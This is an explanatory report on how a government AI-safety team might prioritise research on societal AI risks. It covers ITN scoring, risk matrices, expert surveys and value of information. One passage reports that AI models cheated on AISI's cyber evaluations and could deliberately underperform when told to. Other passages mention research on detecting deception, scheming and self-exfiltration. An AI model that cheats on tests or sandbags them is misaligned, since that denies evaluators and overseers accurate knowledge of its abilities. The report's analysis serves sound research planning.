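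Someone could claim that research can create an indicator for any risk, so a test that accepts this claim alone excludes nothing. The claim should come with a deadline, a budget and a result that would count as failure, such as an indicator that doesn't separate heavy users who are in difficulty from those who are fine. How much to spend on the attempt depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

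### When people or models adapt

An indicator may stop working because someone has a reason to hide what it measures. The NCSC can detect AI frameworks fairly easily because they make a lot of noise on a network, but it warned that this may change if future frameworks "prioritise stealth". The number of detected attacks would then fall, which would look like successful mitigation.

Companies also adapt to how a risk is measured. If a regulator publishes the names of companies that report breaches, some will look less carefully for breaches. A developer that knows which test a government uses may train its models on similar tasks, and their scores will rise faster than their ability to attack real networks.

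AI models can distort their own test results by cheating or by deliberately underperforming. Cheating can give a model a higher score than its ability deserves, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though AISI had no evidence at the time that they did so spontaneously. Evaluators are more likely to notice either problem if they read the record of what a model did as well as its score.

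Using indicators from different layers helps because the same adaptation is unlikely to affect them all. A stealthier framework would reduce the number of attacks that defenders detect, but companies would still find some of their customers' data for sale. If detections fall while losses rise, the team should suspect that the detection count has become unreliable before concluding that the risk has fallen.

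A team can also measure how well its detection works. Suppose friendly testers secretly run 50 mock attacks a year, and defenders notice 40 of them, or 80%. If the defenders also detect 400 real attacks that year, there were probably about 500. Two years later, they detect 300 real attacks but notice only 15 of the 50 mock ones, or 30%, so there were probably about 1,000 real attacks. The number of attacks has probably doubled, even though the indicator, the number detected, has fallen by a quarter. This estimate holds only if the mock attacks are about as hard to notice as the real ones, so the testers have to change their methods as the attackers do.

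## Testing whether a risk can be reduced, and by whom

A team may be able to follow every rise and fall in a risk without being able to reduce it. Tractability, the other half of AISI's feasibility test, is easy to misjudge because it involves three separate questions:

1. Does a remedy exist?
2. Would more research find a remedy, or improve the one people have?
3. Is this team the right one to do that research?

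A risk can be reducible even when a government team is not the right group to research it. A company can stop the invoice scam described earlier by ringing the supplier on a number it already holds. Research might improve this remedy, but a bank that can see the payments may be better placed to do it.

### Risks that need action more than research

An effective remedy makes a risk look tractable, but it may leave little for a researcher to do if others are already applying it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of childhood immunisation. Immunisation is extremely effective, but it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously.

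Much of the autumn's cybercrime seems to be in a similar position. If fixing neglected security basics would prevent nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen, a company two months behind on its fixes needs staff and a deadline rather than another study of AI attackers.

Research can still help when people have a remedy and don't use it. A clerk may skip the call to the supplier because the supplier is in another time zone or a manager wants the invoice paid by noon. A trial of two payment procedures could show which one clerks follow. AISI plans some work of this kind on cyberattacks, to learn what the people who must implement a safeguard need before they adopt it.

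Even when a remedy exists, a better one may be worth finding. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who wrote a series of essays on research priorities in 2014, contrasted handing out bednets, which prevent malaria at a roughly known cost, with looking for a malaria vaccine, which may take an unknown amount of work. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* describes an investigation by Max Dalton that suggested carefully targeted research into neglected diseases could do more good per dollar than the best health programmes a donor can fund directly. So a team should compare the gain from spreading the existing remedy with the expected gain from a better one.

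### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known way to make such comparisons comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), Holden Karnofsky compared causes for the charity evaluator GiveWell to fund by their importance (how much benefit a victory would bring), tractability (how likely a victory was), and crowdedness (how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals, the opposite of neglectedness).

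Later in 2014, Cotton-Barratt gave the three factors exact definitions, which EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out as ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or pound

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra person or pound.

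Here is the calculation for the two risks compared earlier, fraud and AI failures in power grids. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a small increase in spending, for example 1%, has 1% of the effect of doubling it.

| | Fraud | Grid failures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss | £300 million | £150 million |
| Yearly spending on the problem | £10 million | £1 million |
| Share of the loss that doubling the spending would prevent | 10% | 4% |
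| Importance: loss prevented per 1% solved | £3 million | £1.5 million |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more spending | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Neglectedness: % more spending from an extra £100,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Loss prevented by an extra £100,000 | £300,000 | £600,000 |

Fraud is twice as large a problem as grid failures and two and a half times as tractable. But an extra pound spent on grid failures prevents £6 of losses, compared with £3 for fraud, because so few people work on grid failures.

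Grid failures lead by only 0.6 points, which is too little to rely on. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two points mean a factor of ten. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, or a factor of a hundred.

The figure for doubling is hard to estimate when nobody knows whether a remedy is possible. For such research, Cotton-Barratt estimated tractability as *p* ÷ ln(*n*), where *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *n* times its present level. He used the example of nuclear fusion, with annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The benefit per extra dollar is then 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (5 × ln 100), or about $22.

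The logarithm makes this estimate less sensitive to guesses about how much work remains. Each dollar would yield about $43 if the 50% chance came at 10 times the present total, and about $14 if it came at 1,000 times, so a hundredfold disagreement about the amount of work changes the answer only threefold. The estimate is more sensitive to *p*, since a tenfold disagreement about *p* changes the answer tenfold. Experts might easily disagree by that much on a question like "can anyone make companion apps safe for lonely teenagers?"

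### What can go wrong with the calculation

The factors aren't independent, as Karnofsky pointed out from the beginning. To judge how important it is to solve a problem, we need some idea of what a solution would look like, and therefore of what is possible. For example, "solving" overreliance on AI in power grids could mean improving manual backups or keeping AI out of control rooms, and these would prevent different amounts of harm. Tractability depends in turn on crowdedness, because a newcomer is more likely to make progress where existing efforts have gaps.

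Neglectedness is an advantage only if returns diminish, so that early work achieves more than later work. Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of research often grow roughly with the logarithm of spending. Increasing spending from £1 million to £2 million would then achieve as much as increasing it from £10 million to £20 million. But in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022), MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder show that when returns are constant, an additional worker achieves as much as the average one, however many others there are. They suggest directly estimating how much easier progress is now than on average over the whole problem.

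Returns to research can even increase at first. A survey of 50 users of companion apps may be too small to detect any effect on loneliness, while a survey of 5,000 could settle whether there is one. If a team can afford only the small survey, the fact that the topic is neglected is not a reason to choose it. A problem may also be neglected because others tried to solve it and failed.

Estimates of tractability are often little more than guesses. 80,000 Hours calls tractability "typically the hardest" factor to score, because it requires predicting the future, while the other two mostly require measuring the present. Karnofsky thought people could identify unusually tractable or intractable causes, but not make finer distinctions.

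A guess about tractability can be very misleading when the problem is loosely defined. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (BOTECs are back-of-the-envelope calculations) gives the example of a project to vaccinate 100 people. Suppose someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom the project can't reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and neglectedness hardly changes because nobody is reaching those people. Under a common rule of thumb, tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100. Anyone who applies that rule here will conclude that the project has become at least ten times as worthwhile, although the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

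AI risks are easy to stretch in this way. A study of invoice scams looks far more important if the team describes it as work on "trust in digital communication". Lizka also warns against using a broad definition for importance and a narrow one for neglectedness. For example, a team might judge importance by all the fraud in the country, but judge neglectedness by counting only the researchers who call their subject "AI fraud", leaving out thousands of people in banks who work to stop fraud of every kind.

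A team with specific proposals can often do better by estimating what each would achieve. Suppose a trial of payment procedures costs £200,000 and has a 30% chance of finding one that prevents £5 million of losses a year. The expected gain is £1.5 million in the first year, or £7.50 per pound spent. The 30% is still a guess, but people who have run such trials can debate it more easily than "the % of fraud solved by doubling resources". The framework is then mainly useful for deciding which risks deserve proposals.

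### What experts thought $10 million could do

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the most detailed attempt to measure tractability in May 2025. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, and 53 of them rated at least one. The experts used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

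- Importance: solving its core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra investment of about $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, so the highest possible score was 25. These areas came top:

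| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
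| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few raters, the order means little. The second-ranked area had three raters, and it would have fallen to fifth if one of them had scored its tractability one point lower. Experts also chose to rate areas they knew, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether those experts favoured their own research. The broad pattern is more believable. Nine of the top 15 areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while theoretical work on how machine learning operates clustered near the bottom.

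The definition of tractability may have contributed to this pattern, because researchers can easily show a "measurable" advance in testing by publishing a better test. But a better test of cyberattack abilities doesn't prevent an attack unless a developer or defender acts on the result. The definition of importance assumes that somebody implements the solution, so neither rating accounts for the chance that nobody does.

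O'Brien and colleagues separately listed nine areas that the experts considered important but less tractable. The figures below are for importance and then tractability:

- Security: access control (4.75, 2.75), securing the software supply chain (4.57, 3.00), stopping a model from copying itself out of a company's systems (4.00, 2.75), protecting model weights and keys (4.50, 3.25), confidential computing (4.57, 3.43), and detecting altered models or poisoned data (4.00, 3.00).
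- Understanding and overseeing models: how language models reason and where their reasoning fails (5.00, 3.50), getting a model to reveal what it knows (4.25, 3.25), and training stronger models step by step with the help of weaker ones (4.00, 3.22).

The area on reasoning is on the list of hard problems, but the same ratings also place it among the 15 most promising areas, even though its tractability is below the stated minimum of 4.

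A low rating here means only that $10 million over two years wouldn't achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for several of the security areas. The low ratings for access control might also mean that engineers know roughly what to do and mostly have installation left. An organisation with a tenth of the money would need to redo the ratings for its own budget, and some areas that look tractable at $10 million would probably not be tractable at $1 million.

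A team like AISI's can't use the survey to judge which societal risks are tractable, because it rated research areas rather than risks and deliberately excluded policy and social remedies. It also closed in March 2025. Since then, Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of an international meeting that May, has updated an earlier list of priorities, partly because autonomous agents had become more capable and more widely used.

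The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues doesn't fill the gap either. Its ratings with and without mitigation don't show how feasible the mitigation would be or what it would cost. If the ratings for two risks fall by the same amount, the results look equally encouraging, even if reducing one risk takes a new payment rule and reducing the other takes a treaty.

### Mitigation beyond the model

A team that looks only at AI developers will underestimate what people can do about a risk. The threat model for the invoice scam suggests measures at several other points:

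| Measure | Who acts | How the gang might respond |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses to write as somebody's supplier | AI developer | Switch to an open model |
| Clerks ring the supplier on a number already on file | Companies | Pick companies that don't |
| Banks delay the first payment to a new account | Banks | Send a small payment first, then wait |
| The law makes banks bear part of the loss | Parliament and regulators | Look for banks with weak checks |
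| Banks and police freeze stolen money and return it | Banks and police | Move the money faster |

AISI works on some of the model-level measures. For example, it tells developers where their models fail to refuse criminal requests, and it studies how to spot malicious users. For cyberattacks, it also studies how to give defenders better access to AI than attackers have, and how to make targeted systems harder to break into.

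The gang in the earlier example stole £500,000 a year with AI. If refusals prevent only a tenth of its attempts, because it does the rest with an open model, it still steals £450,000. If half of all companies also start making the call to the supplier, and the gang keeps choosing its victims at random, the figure falls to £225,000. If banks then recover 40% of that, the companies' final loss is £135,000. Companies and banks, rather than AI developers, account for £315,000 of the £365,000 reduction.

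The gang may stop choosing companies at random. If it learns which companies make the call, it will send all its emails to the others, and the call will protect the companies that make it without reducing the total stolen. A check by the banks is harder to avoid if every bank adopts it, which is one reason to consider regulation. But the check also delays legitimate payments, and if banks hold up 10,000 of them for every scam they stop, customers will soon demand an exemption.

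Measures outside the model work whichever model the criminals use, and usually don't require proof that AI was involved. Recovery plans can help even when prevention has failed and nobody yet knows why. For example, a stock exchange that can halt trading and cancel faulty orders limits the damage from a crash whether software agents or panicking people caused it. Recovery plans make incidents less severe, not less likely, so a team that only counts incidents will miss this benefit.

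Research on these measures needs people who know the institutions involved. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that received grants of up to £200,000 each in 2025. They include work on how automation affects operators' skills, how to oversee language models in hospitals, and how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. None of these requires training a new frontier model.

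### Choosing the right body for the work

A good problem can still be the wrong one for a particular team. In *Factoring cost-effectiveness*, Cotton-Barratt splits the value of a project into the average return on work in its area and a "leverage ratio", which is how much better or worse the project does than that average. The ratio depends on things like the team's quality and how well its organisation functions.

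Take the earlier returns of £3 per pound for fraud and £6 for grid failures. A government team that can work with police data might do four times as well as average on fraud, and one and a half times as well on grids. A university group might do three times as well as average on fraud, but only half as well on grids because the power companies won't show it their control systems. An extra pound then prevents these losses:

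| | Fraud | Grid failures |
|---|---|---|
| Government team | £12 | £9 |
| University group | £9 | £3 |

If it were working alone, the government team should choose fraud. But if the two bodies split the problems and spend £1 million each, they prevent £18 million of losses when the government team takes grids and £15 million when it takes fraud. The government team is better at both, but its advantage is greater on grids. Economists call this comparative advantage, and 80,000 Hours recommends thinking this way whenever several people or groups can coordinate. A research body therefore needs to know what others are good at as well as what they are working on.

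The case for government research is strongest where companies have little reason to do the work. Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot company £10 million and save the public £50 million, but bring the company only £2 million in goodwill. The company probably won't build it. Such gaps between public and company benefit may be common. Experts in the Delphi study rated AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies as most responsible for addressing the risks, but not as most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned.

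Some research could hurt the company that pays for it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want to understate what its model can do to meet a regulatory standard, which gives it a reason to neglect research on hidden abilities. They add that companies, including Anthropic, have done some of this work anyway.

Access to data can matter as much as incentives. In the invoice scam, the AI company sees the requests, the telephone company sees the calls, the bank sees the payment and the police see the complaint, but none of them can follow the scam from start to finish. Competing banks may be reluctant to show one another their losses, so a public body that keeps the figures confidential has a better chance of combining the data. AISI also has police and security partners and early access to some models, which few universities could arrange.

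Government has weaknesses too. It may avoid findings that embarrass a minister, and people may reasonably object to letting it watch what they do with AI. Experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey wanted monitoring of AI agents to be funded, but they raised this objection and suggested keeping the monitoring outside direct government control. A government team also depends on companies for much of its evidence. In May 2026, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Such partnerships may provide data that outsiders could not otherwise see, but the company can end them.

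Before starting, the team should ask who else would do the work. If a bank that loses money to fraud every week would do it, the team can probably leave the research to the bank and ask to see the results. Even when nobody else would take the work on, the team can still bring in others who know the field. For example, one of AISI's grants went to a project on AI in high-hazard workplaces led partly by the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which knows far more about chemical plants than an AI institute could quickly learn.

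## Combining the tests, with a worked example

The tests give each risk several ratings, which will often conflict. For example, the most severe risk may be the hardest to track, or the one that is easiest to reduce may do little harm. AISI's wording suggests that a risk should pass all three tests, but it gives no way to rank the risks that pass, so two people could agree on every rating and still choose different risks.

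A team can combine its ratings using one of four rules:

- Gates: drop any risk that falls below a minimum standard on any test.
- Weighted sum: multiply each rating by a weight and add up the results.
- Product: multiply the ratings together.
- Portfolio: spend most of the budget on risks that pass the gates, and reserve the rest for serious risks that fail one.

Here are the first three rules applied to four risks. The ratings are invented. A 5 means most enabled by AI, most severe, easiest to track or easiest to reduce.

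| Risk | Enablement | Severity | Trackability | Tractability | Gate of 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Pass | 17 | 300 |
| Emotional dependence | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Pass | 15 | 180 |
| Financial instability | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Pass | 13 | 108 |
| Loss of control of AI | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Fail | 12 | 60 |

The sum and the product rank the risks in the same order, and the gate removes the risk that both rank last. This agreement depends on how the team numbered its scales.

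### Gates

A gate of 3 removes loss of control because the risk scores only 2 for trackability and tractability. The risk would still fail if the team found that the harm would be a thousand times worse than it had thought. A team that uses a gate is therefore assuming that no amount of severity can make up for a rating below the minimum. A gate also ignores every difference above the minimum, so the team can't use it to decide whether fraud or financial instability should come first.

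A gate suits a test that defines the team's job. Malaria is severe, well tracked and treatable, but AI has almost nothing to do with it, so a team that studies AI risks should drop it regardless of its other ratings. A gate on tractability is harder to justify, because a small chance of preventing an enormous harm may be worth more than a good chance of preventing a modest one.

With a gate, small disagreements about the threshold or the ratings can also change which risks are kept. A gate of 2 would keep all four risks, and a gate of 4 would remove all four, since even fraud has a 3 for severity. With the gate at 3, each of the three risks that pass has at least one rating of exactly 3, so one sceptical rater could remove any of them by lowering that rating by a single point.

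People who set gates don't always keep to them. O'Brien and colleagues set a minimum tractability rating of 4, but their list of promising research still includes how language models reason and the safety of interactions among AI agents, which was rated 3.86. Multiplying importance by tractability gives almost exactly the same result, about 17.5, for research on how language models reason and research on validating interpretability methods, but only the interpretability research passes the gate.

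### Sums and products

Adding the scores with equal weights makes a point of severity count the same as a point of trackability or tractability anywhere on the scale. Making a catastrophe slightly easier to track would add as much to the total as moving a risk from "severe" to "catastrophic".

Weighting the tests changes how many points on one test make up for a point on another, but that number stays the same at every score. If severity has a weight of *w* and the other three tests have a weight of 1, fraud scores 14 + 3*w* and loss of control scores 7 + 5*w*. They tie when *w* is 3.5. Someone who thinks loss of control should come first therefore has to argue that a point of severity is worth more than 3.5 points on any other test. Such a weight seems less extreme once one considers how much harm a point of severity represents.

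A sum also lets high ratings offset a failed test. Malaria might score 1 for enablement and 5 for everything else, for a total of 16, so a list of AI risks would rank it above emotional dependence.

When ratings are multiplied, the comparison depends on the ratios between them, so doubling one rating makes up for halving another. Loss of control has 5/3 times the severity of fraud, but fraud has 5/3 times the enablement, so these two differences cancel out. Fraud's overall score is five times as high because its trackability is two and a half times as high and its tractability is twice as high.

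Multiplying makes sense if each rating stands for a real quantity. The harm a team can expect to prevent is roughly the total harm, times the share due to AI, times the chance of noticing the problem in time, times the share that somebody could then prevent. If any of these is zero, the work prevents nothing. A scale that starts at 1 can't include a zero, so malaria's product of 125 is still higher than financial instability's.

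The formula also assumes that mitigation depends on tracking. Some safeguards, such as a limit on what an AI agent can do without approval, work even if nobody detects the danger in advance. For risks that these safeguards can mitigate, the team should leave trackability out of the multiplication.

Adding the logarithms of several numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so adding scores is the right rule when one point multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor on every scale. 80,000 Hours designed its scales that way. Most teams write descriptions for each level and number them afterwards, so there is no reason to expect a point of severity to represent the same factor as a point of trackability.

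### What a point of severity is worth

Suppose that each point of severity means ten times more harm, a more cautious assumption than the roughly hundredfold steps on Saeri and colleagues' scale. Let severity 3 be one unit of harm, so that 4 is ten units and 5 is a hundred, and turn the other ratings into fractions of 5. The order changes:

| Risk | Harm | Enablement | Trackability | Tractability | Value |
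|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Financial instability | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.16 |
| Fraud | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The raters' judgments are the same, but loss of control has moved from last to first, and its value is now twelve times that of fraud.

The weak point of this result is the two low ratings for loss of control, trackability and tractability, whose product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That product would have to fall to 0.8 ÷ (100 × 0.6), or about 0.013, for loss of control to score the same as fraud. So the team could have overestimated it by a factor of nearly twelve, and loss of control would still rank ahead of fraud.

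The rating scale makes this margin look safer than it is. The lowest possible rating, 1 out of 5, becomes a fraction of 0.2. Even with a 1 on both tests, loss of control would score 2.4 and still come first. Yet the true chance of noticing a loss of control in time may be 10%, and the share of the harm anyone could then prevent may also be 10%. The two fractions would then multiply to 0.01 rather than 0.04, and fraud would come first. Tractability can vary by factors of ten just as severity can, so a team that allows for such wide variation only in severity favours catastrophes.

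### Why scores mislead

These ratings are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 3 but how much worse is not defined. People often multiply such ratings to fill in a risk matrix, a table of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a score or a colour.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) presents a mathematical analysis of these tables and finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

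*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains how this can happen. Cox used a matrix with two levels each for frequency and severity. A hazard was low risk if both were low, medium if one was high, and high if both were high. Cox then assumed that frequency fell steadily as severity rose.

Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both are low, so the matrix rates the hazard low, and its actual risk (severity times frequency) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. The matrix rates it medium, but its actual risk is 0.035, a quarter as much. With this formula, the same reversal happens for every pair of a low and a medium hazard, so using the matrix to pick the greater risk from such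 a pair is always wrong, which is worse than the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice, using Canadian data on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. But in the real data, every risk in a higher category was larger than those below it. They found exceptions only after they generated extra data points to fill a gap between the common infections and the rare ones. They concluded that people can keep using matrices to inform decisions as long as they understand the problem and don't rely on the matrix alone.

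The AI example resembles Cox's bad case because its most severe risk has the lowest ratings for trackability and tractability, and its two mildest risks have the highest. This pattern is probably common, since people have more practice measuring and reducing everyday harms than catastrophes. Where it occurs, scores are least reliable for the choice the team finds hardest.

Weighting the scores doesn't fix them if nobody can explain how the weights were chosen. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army matrix that gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and consequence a weight of 0.6, with no explanation for either. In that matrix, a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, the same as a marginal loss that is highly likely. Wall argues that risk depends on likelihood, consequence and how much the person responsible wants to avoid each outcome. A score that leaves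 out that person's preferences reflects somebody else's instead.

The best remedy is to replace scores with quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for numerical ranges and probability distributions, which also show how uncertain each estimate is. A team could write "£50 million to £500 million a year" instead of "severity 3". Where it has to use levels, it can label them to show their relative sizes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. When each level was a multiple of the one before, participants understood the matrix better with labels such as 1, 5, 25 and 125 than with 1, 2, 3 and 4. The labels did not change whether people preferred to reduce a risk's impact or its likelihood. Still, someone who sees 1, 10 and 100 in the severity column is less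 likely to add them to a trackability rating of 4.

### Reserving money for risks that fail a gate

The fourth rule avoids an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose the team has £1 million a year. It spends £800,000 on the three risks that pass the gate and reserves £200,000 for severe risks that fail it. Loss of control then gets some funding no matter how hard it is to track, but never more than £200,000, even if it turns out to be extremely severe. The size of the reserve now determines how the team trades severity against feasibility, and an outsider can question that more easily than a weight in a spreadsheet.

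The rule assumes diminishing returns. The first £200,000 spent on a risk usually achieves more than the fifth. If every pound achieved as much as the one before, the team should give everything to loss of control, which has the highest value at 9.6. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, the best split is in proportion to the values in the table, which gives about £736,000 to loss of control, £166,000 to financial instability, £61,000 to fraud and £37,000 to emotional dependence.

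The international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, according to Saeri and colleagues. A research team should use a similar method, but replace expected harm with the harm its work could prevent. Otherwise it will spend most of its money on the worst risks, even if nothing can be done about them.

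Few teams would put three-quarters of their budget into one risk based on a guess that each extra point of severity means ten times more harm. A fixed reserve is a compromise for teams that don't trust the scores enough to follow them and want to account for what the scores leave out.

A portfolio also lets the team consider how its projects depend on one another. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that ranking projects and funding them from the top down doesn't give the greatest benefit when their uncertain results are correlated. Suppose a team can fund two of three safeguards against the same scams and needs only one to work. Two rely on data from the same bank and have a 50% chance of working, but they either both work or both fail. The third uses police data and has an independent 40% chance. Ranking selects the two bank projects, which together have a 50%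 chance of producing a working safeguard. Funding one bank project and the police project raises that chance to 70%.

Reserve money should go first toward fixing whatever made the risk fail a test. For loss of control, that might mean building an indicator or testing whether a proposed safeguard works at all. An organization can also hold a reserve above the level of a single team, as AISI does by leaving loss of control to another of its teams.

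### How health researchers score their options

Global health researchers have combined ratings like these for two decades. Their most thoroughly tried method is named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which developed it with World Bank funding. By 2025, researchers had published more than 200 exercises based on it, according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025). Igor Rudan led the method's development and has co-written much of the literature assessing it, so its reputation rests partly on its designers' own accounts.

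An exercise usually has five steps:

1. The organisers define the context: whose health, which problem, where, how soon they want results, and how much risk the funder will accept.
2. Researchers propose ideas, and the organisers merge the duplicates to leave no more than about 200.
3. Researchers score every idea separately, without discussing it, on five criteria: whether a study could answer the question, whether the result would lead to an effective treatment, whether anyone could deliver that treatment, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal.
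4. The organisers average the answers to give each idea a score from 0 to 100.
5. People outside the research group, such as patients and health workers, may give the criteria weights or minimum scores.

In *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia*, experts answered questions such as whether a study would get ethical approval without major concerns. "Yes" counted as 1, "no" as 0 and "informed but undecided" as 0.5, and experts left a blank if they didn't know enough to answer. The resulting score measures what Rudan calls "collective optimism", so a score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of success.

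The most useful feature of the method for an AI team may be that experts rate research questions, which are much narrower than diseases or risks. "Loss of control" may deserve a 2 for tractability, but "can a monitor tell when a model is hiding a step from its overseer?" may be answerable in a year. If the team applies a gate to the broad risk, it may never consider the good questions within it.

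The standard rule is an average, which works like a sum with equal weights, and the optional minimum scores are gates. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the first 50 exercises to see what difference weights and gates made. Only 12 involved outside stakeholders. Where organisers applied weights, the rankings hardly changed. The top 20 ideas in South Africa were the same with and without weights, as were the top 15 in an Indian exercise on diseases that people catch from animals.

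The weighting method probably explains some of this. Stakeholders ranked the criteria, and the organisers divided the average possible rank by each criterion's mean rank. With five criteria, a mean rank of 2.47 gives a weight of 3 ÷ 2.47, or 1.21. This method can't produce extreme weights. In the AI example, suppose every stakeholder ranked severity first and the other three tests had equal mean ranks. Severity would get a weight of 2.5 and each of the others 0.83, a ratio of three to one. Loss of control needs a ratio above 3.5 to beat fraud, so fraud would still come first.

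A Malaysian project, *Research funding impact and priority setting*, instead asked stakeholders to divide 100 ringgit among feasibility, impact and severity. Someone who cares mostly about severity can give it 90 ringgit, so this method lets people express much stronger preferences. But stakeholders may not favour severity. In *Research priorities in maternal and neonatal health in Africa*, rankings by 42 stakeholders produced a weight of 1.10 for answerability and 0.66 for disease reduction.

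The gates worked even less well. Stakeholders could reject any idea that scored below, say, 80% on equity, however good it was otherwise. But they usually set minimums of 25–30%, and almost every idea passed. Yoshida and colleagues think the stakeholders didn't understand what the scores meant. Anyone setting a gate of 3 out of 5 could have the same problem.

The number of raters matters too. Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 raters. O'Brien and colleagues had only three or four raters for most of their top areas. Stable rankings can still be wrong, since fifty experts from the same field may all overlook the same things.

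Some evidence suggests that people act on the results. Rudan describes a study by World Health Organization staff of 20 priorities for newborn health set in 2014. By 2022, researchers had taken up eight to a high degree, eleven to a moderate degree and one hardly at all. Nobody knows how much of this work they would have done without the list. According to *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, nine of the original top ten concerned better ways to deliver existing treatments. Health services had good reasons to want those improvements anyway.

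The method is also less common in official practice than its popularity in journals suggests. *Ethics and health research priority setting* reports that 26% of 165 published exercises from 2001 to 2014 used it, but only 30 of 2,145 research priorities set at World Health Organization headquarters between 2002 and 2017 came from it.

### When uncertainty is a reason to do research

A poorly understood risk can be a strong candidate for a research body, because research is how people come to understand a risk. All the rules so far treat such a risk as a weak candidate. Value of information quantifies how much understanding the risk better would improve a decision.

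Suppose a harm would cost 100 if it is real, and the government can buy a remedy for 10 that removes it completely. If the chance that the harm is real is 0.2, doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, so the government should buy the remedy. If it could first learn for certain whether the harm is real, it would buy the remedy only in the 20% of cases where it is, at an expected cost of 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8. At a probability of 0.9, the government would buy the remedy almost regardless, and perfect information would save only 1.

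| Chance that the harm is real | Best choice without information | Expected cost | Expected cost with perfect information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Do nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | Buy the remedy | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | Buy the remedy | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | Buy the remedy | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A risk that is probably not real can therefore be a better research topic than one that almost certainly is. Uncertainty is a reason to do research when the answer could change what somebody does. In this example, research is most valuable when the probability that the risk is real is 0.1, because buying the remedy and doing nothing then have the same expected cost and the decision could most easily go either way. Research is less valuable at 0.5, even though people are most uncertain there. At 0.9, the government needs a remedy more than another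 study.

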